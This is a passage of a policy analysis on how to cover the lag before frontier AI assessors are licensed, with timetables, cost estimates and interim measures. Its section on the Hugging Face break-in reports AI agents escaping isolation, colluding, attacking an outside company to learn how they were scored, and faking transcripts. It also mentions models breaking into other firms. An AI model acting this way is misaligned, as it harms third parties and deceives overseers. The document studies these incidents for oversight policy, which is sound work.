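Postponement is at least visible, so legislators and journalists can complain about it. A queue protects customers, but developers would keep using the waiting models internally. Quick checks are probably the worst outcome. If Tern, the imaginary assessor, has two weeks instead of four months, it can only repeat a few of Larch's tests and read some documents, but it may still issue the same certificate. The lag would then appear to be over, and officials would have little reason to keep looking for more assessors.

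Delays could also lead to automatic permission, as in OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law. CAISI would have to evaluate the most capable models before release but couldn't block them, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release without penalty. Khan (2026) objects in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that the requirement would be weakest whenever CAISI was busiest. A law that relied on private assessors would have the same weakness if it let models through when no assessor was free.

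The shortage of experts could also be worse than estimated earlier. The estimate of 90 expert-days for one risk assumed that the METR team worked for three weeks, but Lorica says it spent 11. Six people working full-time for 11 weeks would spend 330 expert-days. At that rate, assessing that one risk twice a year at five developers would take 55% of the assumed supply of experts instead of 15%.

### Legal effects that start too early

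Legislators can end a state law in a day, but a federal assessment scheme takes years to build. Khan warns that if Congress enacts OpenAI's blueprint and ends the state laws first, they will be gone before the federal replacement works.

The FRONTIER Act has a similar problem, which affects more than the Illinois audits. If courts read the bill as its sponsors do, California couldn't enforce SB 53's duty to publish a safety framework during the year before the federal duty began. Developers would probably leave their existing frameworks online, but California couldn't penalise a company that didn't follow its own.

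The bill would stop states from requiring adequacy assessments of frontier models during the three years or so before the first federal reports. No state currently requires one.

Audits could also carry weight in court too soon. SB 813's clause on audits takes effect on 1 January 2027, a year before California has to publish its criteria for IVOs. If judges apply the clause to audits by unapproved assessors, a developer could defend itself with a weak audit. The damage should be limited, because the audit wouldn't decide the case and the injured person's lawyers could challenge it.

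Public trust is harder to predict. In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) hope that independent verification will become a trusted signal, as financial audits have. But months before an assessment began, Larch could announce that it had hired a licensed assessor. A hospital that mistook the announcement for an assessment result might do less checking of its own. There is no evidence yet that this has happened with AI.

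### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test in which each AI agent had to break into a target program in a specified way. By the test designers' estimate, 30% to 40% of the targets were impossible to break into that way, so many agents looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was scored, although they recognised that the attack was outside their task. The attack began on 11 July and lasted about two days.

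No approved assessor was checking OpenAI at the time. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors introduced the bill ten days after the attack ended.

The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July. They received about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files. METR estimates the transcripts contained just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board. The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers.

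The investigators couldn't run the main model, which OpenAI had locked away, or search OpenAI's systems themselves. The agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the transcripts, and the investigators couldn't rule out subtler tampering. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded the quality of its safeguards, how training had produced the behaviour, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. The public therefore has a good account of what the agents did but little explanation of why they did it. According to The Decoder, METR has said that a full inquiry into causes could take weeks or months.

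An approved assessor whose job was to test models before release would probably have missed this, because about 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI didn't intend to release. A yearly compliance audit would probably have missed it too, unless it happened to sample the right records.

An assessor with continuous access to internal records would have had a fair chance of noticing something wrong. OpenAI has said agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May, and a model first gained administrator access to the system behind the main board on 26 June. That left about two months for someone reading transcripts to raise the alarm. The FRONTIER Act's six-monthly reports might have come too late, so the assessor would have needed a quicker way to report the problem, and OpenAI would have had to act on the warning.

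Incidents at Anthropic also suggest that reading the records can uncover incidents. Its models had broken into three outside companies after a contractor accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. Freedman and Hadfield, who support the FRONTIER Act, report that nobody detected this for months, until Anthropic searched its records in response to OpenAI's disclosure. An assessor that thought to look could have done the same search earlier.

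Access alone isn't enough. METR had access to OpenAI's internal models when it warned of rogue deployments that spring, but it had no power to make any company change its systems.

### Reasons to worry less about the lag

At least some of the 75 models in the coverage gap would still be tested. METR has already piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promises to bring in evaluators from several organisations to verify safety practices and report incidents, and OpenAI has begun publishing reports on unexpected behaviour by its models. If the developers with the riskiest models keep doing this, an official scheme might add little for a few years. But the companies choose what outsiders may examine and publish, and a company under commercial pressure can stop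 inviting them.

Rushing to approve assessors creates its own problems. The Pentagon's accreditation body approved firms without properly checking their staff, and its process still wasn't fast. In frontier AI, a weak early assessor could gain clients and experience that make it hard to replace.

More time can also produce better findings. The Hugging Face investigators began with about 285 transcripts, then significantly expanded and revised their report after OpenAI gave them the larger set. Assessors licensed now would also have to improvise some of their measurements because, as Khan notes, there is no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI's progress at improving itself.

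The argument for delay applies more strongly to granting permanent licences than to starting work. Assessors learn by assessing, and the investigators improved their report by going back for more data, which they couldn't have done if they had waited for a perfect method.

### How soon the danger comes

In November 2026 Paul Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. He worries that training rewards models for high scores instead of real help, and that they are learning to game the grading. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were trying to game their grading. One of the investigators, writing in Planned Obsolescence, called the incident a major warning shot and possibly the last one. But neither the incident nor METR's measurements show that a takeover is likely.

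Sceptics can point to much of the same evidence. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low. Lorica notes that much of the evidence for faster progress comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on METR's data, predicted that progress would slow in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning took up a larger share of computing budgets. Yet the same post gave a median estimate of three years until artificial general intelligence, so people who expect a slowdown don't necessarily expect a long wait.

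How much the lag matters depends heavily on whose forecast is right. The table shows how much of the danger comes before every developer has had a first report, under the middle timetable and the shortened 20-month one. It assumes that a federal law takes effect in March 2027 and that the danger is spread evenly over a period starting in November 2026.

| Period over which the danger is spread | Before first reports, 36-month lag | Before first reports, 20-month lag |
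|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 100% | 67% |
| 10 years | 33% | 20% |
| 20 years | 17% | 10% |

If Christiano's timing is right, a 36-month lag makes the scheme useless, because the first reports arrive four months after the three years end. If the danger is instead spread over 20 years, cutting the lag by 16 months covers only another 7% of it.

Suppose that careful assessors would prevent a fifth of the catastrophes that could occur while they are operating, and that rushing would permanently halve this to a tenth. If the danger is spread over 20 years, the careful scheme prevents about 17% of it (0.83 × 0.2) and the rushed one 9% (0.9 × 0.1). If all of the danger comes within three years, the careful scheme prevents nothing and the rushed one about 3%. If someone is unsure which of these two views is right but thinks the total danger is the same on both, rushing prevents more in expectation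 only if they give the three-year view at least a 70% chance.

The fractions prevented are invented, and the 70% would fall if rushed assessors improved with experience. Even with these caveats, the calculation supports licensing weak assessors only if catastrophe is probably very near. Writing the rules sooner or starting voluntary work now would reduce quality only slightly, so it makes sense even for people who think Christiano is probably wrong.

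## Covering the gap with interim measures

If an assurance law takes effect before any assessors are approved, officials can still call on government testers, a few independent evaluators and the developers' own staff. Some interim measures could start within weeks, others need new legal powers, and most need an end date.

### What government testers do now

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the UK AI Security Institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. The institute has also recruited strong technical staff despite paying less than companies do. But it can't compel developers to hand over their models. Its access depends on their goodwill, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that this access has come under threat.

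CAISI, which the Trump administration has renamed CAISSI, has the same legal weakness and far less money. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year loan. The British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times the staff. The developers' documents on GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the British testers found and none that CAISI found, though the developers chose what to list.

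An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up voluntary federal testing of AI models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advises developers to allow for up to 30 days of government access before a release and to prepare for classified tests of hacking ability. Alston & Bird, another law firm, notes that the order disclaims any authority to require a licence or permission. The White House finished the testing framework in August but still hadn't published it on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training for them, but if the pass mark is also secret, the public can't judge what passing means.

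### Whether government should do the whole job

Governments usually turn to private assessors when there is too much work for officials, as the Pentagon did to assess its contractors. Khan argues that this reason barely applies when there are about five leading developers to assess. Government could assess them itself, perhaps sooner, with easier access to classified information and without taking money from the companies.

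The claim that a government team would be faster looks right, because it needs no licensing rules or applications. On the middle estimates used for the private timetable, experts would need 12 months to write the standards while the team hired people, followed by four months for fieldwork and two for reports. The total is 18 months, compared with 36 for the private route, if the law gives the team a right of access so that it doesn't have to negotiate.

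Stein and colleagues propose splitting the work between public bodies and private firms. They scored nine existing auditing regimes on how badly a failure could hurt outsiders, how uncertain the risks are, how costly the checks are, how sensitive the information is and how concentrated the market is. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the scores were high. In aviation, public bodies help write the tests, collect the evidence and judge it. For radio devices, private firms do the checks and officials mainly check the firms.

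For AI, public testers or experts they appoint would run the tests that need deep access to a model or involve secrets about weapons. Private firms could audit governance and most security, and run simple tests that use only a model's answers. The study is a useful guide to the division of labour, but it shows who does the checking in each industry and doesn't measure how well they do it. Public control of aviation, one of its main examples, did not prevent the safety failures of the 737 MAX.

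The most familiar objection to government testing is that governments pay less than AI developers. Khan accepts that a credible team has to hire people from the developers, and that special hiring rules would speed up recruitment but not close the pay gap. The British institute's record suggests that enough good people will accept lower pay, at least for a small team.

Political pressure is harder to answer, and CAISI's past year is the best evidence of it. In April the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. His successor resigned in July. In June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models, and they later asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Transformer reports that CAISI apparently tested one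 of Anthropic's models days before the government forced the model offline, and that CAISI's findings seem to have had little effect on the decision. Some people nevertheless think being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

A government assessor can therefore be independent of developers without being independent of the president. A political appointee could also threaten private assessors' licences, but several firms are harder to silence than one office.

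Government testers should probably run all the early checks and permanently keep the tests that need the deepest access, while private assessors take over the rest. Replacing the private market altogether with government testing would make sense only if the law gave the testing body a right of access, a duty to publish and a director whom the White House couldn't easily remove. The AI Security and Innovation Act, which a House committee marked up in June, would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million, but Transformer's account suggests it would mostly let CAISI continue its present work.

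### The size of the testing team

At the recent pace, five developers would release about six flagship models a quarter. If testers examine each model for two risks and spend 90 expert-days on each risk, they need 6 × 2 × 90 = 1,080 expert-days a quarter. If each tester spends 45 days a quarter running tests and the rest building new ones, the work takes 24 people.

At $500,000 a person, the team would cost $12 million a year. Computing for 25 models at $400,000 each would add $10 million. The $22 million total is slightly more than the House bill would authorise for all of CAISI's work, but about a quarter of the British institute's budget. If each risk took 330 expert-days, the higher figure for METR's work at Anthropic, the team would need 88 people and the total would rise to about $54 million.

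The 24 testers might also come from the same small group that private assessors need. If 12 of the assumed 40 outside experts joined the government, the private supply would fall by 30%. The government should therefore recruit mostly from universities, national laboratories and the developers, or borrow evaluators for a fixed period.

### Borrowed experts and provisional licences

Borrowing people, known as secondment, is faster than hiring them. A biologist could join the testing team for a year while keeping a job elsewhere. Someone on loan from Larch, the imaginary developer, shouldn't judge Larch's models or its competitors'. Such people are more useful for building tests and explaining how developers work. Britain could also lend a few testers, since its institute already has an agreement with CAISI to share research and testing.

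A provisional licence would let an existing evaluator start official work before the permanent rules are ready, as the temporary programme for health records did. To get one, Tern, the imaginary assessor, would have to find planted faults in a model, disclose its funding and show that it can protect secrets. The licence would cover only the risks for which Tern had passed the test, and every report would carry the word "provisional". Government testers would repeat some of Tern's work, which would also give officials the evidence they need for a permanent licence.

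The licence should expire after 18 months, with a single six-month extension for assessors that have already applied for a permanent licence. Officials could start sooner by hiring evaluators as contractors to the government team. Stein and colleagues similarly suggest keeping a pool of accredited experts whom a public body can appoint quickly.

### Starting with a few risks and developers

Cyber and biological risks are the best places to start because testers already have some methods for them but lack methods for loss of control. But a test of hacking ability shows only whether a model can break into a system, not whether it would do so unasked, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Work on loss of control therefore has to begin at once, even if the first official tests cover other risks.

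Starting with the largest developers also makes sense, since they have the strongest models and can handle the disruption. The FRONTIER Act does this, but it counts developers as very large only if they pass both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. King would apply the duty to developers that pass either one.

Interim measures that cover only large developers give temporary protection, even if the group is well chosen. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, whose weights anyone can download, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Testers can examine open models without permission, but nobody can recall them once they are released. For cyber risks, the months before open models catch up are mainly useful for fixing the weaknesses that testers find in other people's software.

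### Risk reports, incidents and whistleblowers

Risk reports are the quickest measure to set up, because several developers already publish them and must disclose how they manage risk under California's SB 53. Khan would specify what each report must contain and when it is due, and have developers file an unredacted copy with a regulator. Someone also has to settle disputes over redactions. Officials could then pay METR or another evaluator to review each report within a set period, such as 30 days. A reviewer can spot weak reasoning in a report but can't find a fault that the developer left out.

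State laws could keep these duties in force while a federal scheme starts up. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have overridden some of them. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported in December that neither the Act's revised version nor the two rival bills would pre-empt stronger state laws.

Incident reporting often stalls over what counts as an incident. Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents in 2022, and Khan wrote four years later that the government still hadn't settled which incidents companies must report. An AI law could begin with a short list: a model enters a computer system without permission, someone steals a model's weights, or a model disables its monitoring. The list must cover incidents involving internal models. In its blueprint for a federal law, OpenAI asks for reports on "deployed models", which could exclude the internal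 research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

Congress could protect employees who report an incident that their company hides by copying the whistleblower protections in financial law or SB 53. Khan warns that vague terms such as "severe risk" would make these protections hard to enforce, so the law should protect anyone who reasonably believes that a listed incident has happened. Employees of assessors and government testers need the same protection.

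### Emergency powers

The US government has already shown that it can restrict a model within hours. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order barring foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it disabled both models for every customer. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the order gave no details of the security concern. It believed the government was reacting to a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards that had exposed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find.

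Administration officials, however, said they acted after Amazon raised concerns and Anthropic failed to respond seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 26 June the Commerce Secretary let approved organisations use Mythos again but reserved the right to change the list at any time. Fortune (2026) reported that Fable was available worldwide again about two weeks after the order. It's not clear how Anthropic resolved the government's concerns, so outsiders can't judge whether the order was justified.

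Export controls are also a poor tool for this job. They restrict who may use a model, so a dangerous internal model could keep running as long as only Americans used it. The time-limited emergency orders in the FRONTIER Act would be better. Any such power should require a written technical finding. The developer should see the finding within a few days and be able to challenge it before someone other than the official who issued the order. Officials also need a milder option, such as limiting a release to vetted customers, which the administration asked OpenAI to do with GPT-5.6 in June.

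### When a release should depend on an assessment

Interim checks can inform release decisions long before the law makes release depend on them. If the law requires approval too early, models will wait in a queue or assessors will rush their work. According to Hashim and colleagues, Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Its effect would therefore depend heavily on how many testers the government could hire. The same caution applies to tying legal benefits, such as a defence in court or a lower insurance requirement, to interim checks.

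Officials should wait for two consecutive quarters in which nearly every check finished on time and repeat tests found no serious faults that the first assessor had missed. Even then, some checks will run late. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission when the government misses its deadline. For example, testers could get a single 30-day extension, during which the developer could release the model only to vetted customers.

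Federal purchasing requirements can start earlier because the government already controls what it buys. An agency could refuse to buy a model that government testers hadn't examined, and a developer that objected to the testing could still sell to everyone else.

The start times below are judgements. They assume that the law already grants the necessary powers.

| Measure | Could start after | Should end |
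|---|---|---|
| Government tests for one risk | A few weeks | When private assessors take over; the deepest tests stay |
| Outside reviews of risk reports | 1–3 months | When full assessments cover the same ground |
| Seconded experts | 2–3 months | After one year each |
| Incident reports and whistleblower protection | 1–3 months | Never |
| Emergency orders | Immediately | On each order's expiry date |
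| Provisional licences | About 9 months | After 18 months, or 24 with an extension |
| Releases that depend on assessment | About 2 years | When a better safeguard replaces them |

### A two-year plan

The plan below starts on 1 March 2027, the date used for the earlier timetable. It assumes that a temporary licensing rule comes out within six months and that testers have a right to access new models, including internal ones that outperform anything the developer has released.

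| Quarter | Who checks a new model | Test for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Mar–May 2027 | Government testers, for cyber risks; an outside evaluator reviews the developer's risk report | Testers get every new model at least 30 days before release |
| 2: Jun–Aug 2027 | Government testers, for cyber and biological risks | They finish at least five of six models on time; officials publish the licensing rule |
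| 3: Sep–Nov 2027 | Government testers, with licence applicants working beside them | At least three applicants find eight of ten planted faults |
| 4: Dec 2027–Feb 2028 | Provisional assessors check half the models; government testers check the rest and repeat the assessors' work | The repeats reveal no serious fault that an assessor missed |
| 5: Mar–May 2028 | Government testers, while assessors begin examining two whole companies | Both companies give the assessors full access |
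| 6: Jun–Aug 2028 | Government testers, while assessors finish those two companies | Both reports reach a clear conclusion on adequacy |
| 7: Sep–Nov 2028 | Government testers, while assessors begin on the other three companies | Permanently licensed assessors can cover all five |
| 8: Dec 2028–Feb 2029 | Government testers for cyber and biological risks; licensed assessors for other risks and the company's safeguards | All five reports are in, and at least 11 of the last 12 models had their checks on time |

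If the last test is met, releases depend on assessment from March 2029. If any stage fails, officials publish the reason and repeat the stage in the next quarter.

The plan is optimistic about private assessors because it allows three months for applications, while the middle estimate for the private timetable allows eight. Using eight months would delay everything from the fourth quarter onward by five months. The plan may also have too few experts for the last three companies. Examining them in depth would take 2,400 expert-days in six months. The 40 outside experts could supply 3,000, but only 2,100 if the government had hired 12 of them and not sent them back.

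Government testing would continue during these delays. It would cover about 44 of the roughly 50 flagship models released over the two years for both cyber and biological risks, and the other six for cyber risks only. These checks are much narrower than an adequacy assessment, but without them a delay in licensing would leave these models with no official check.
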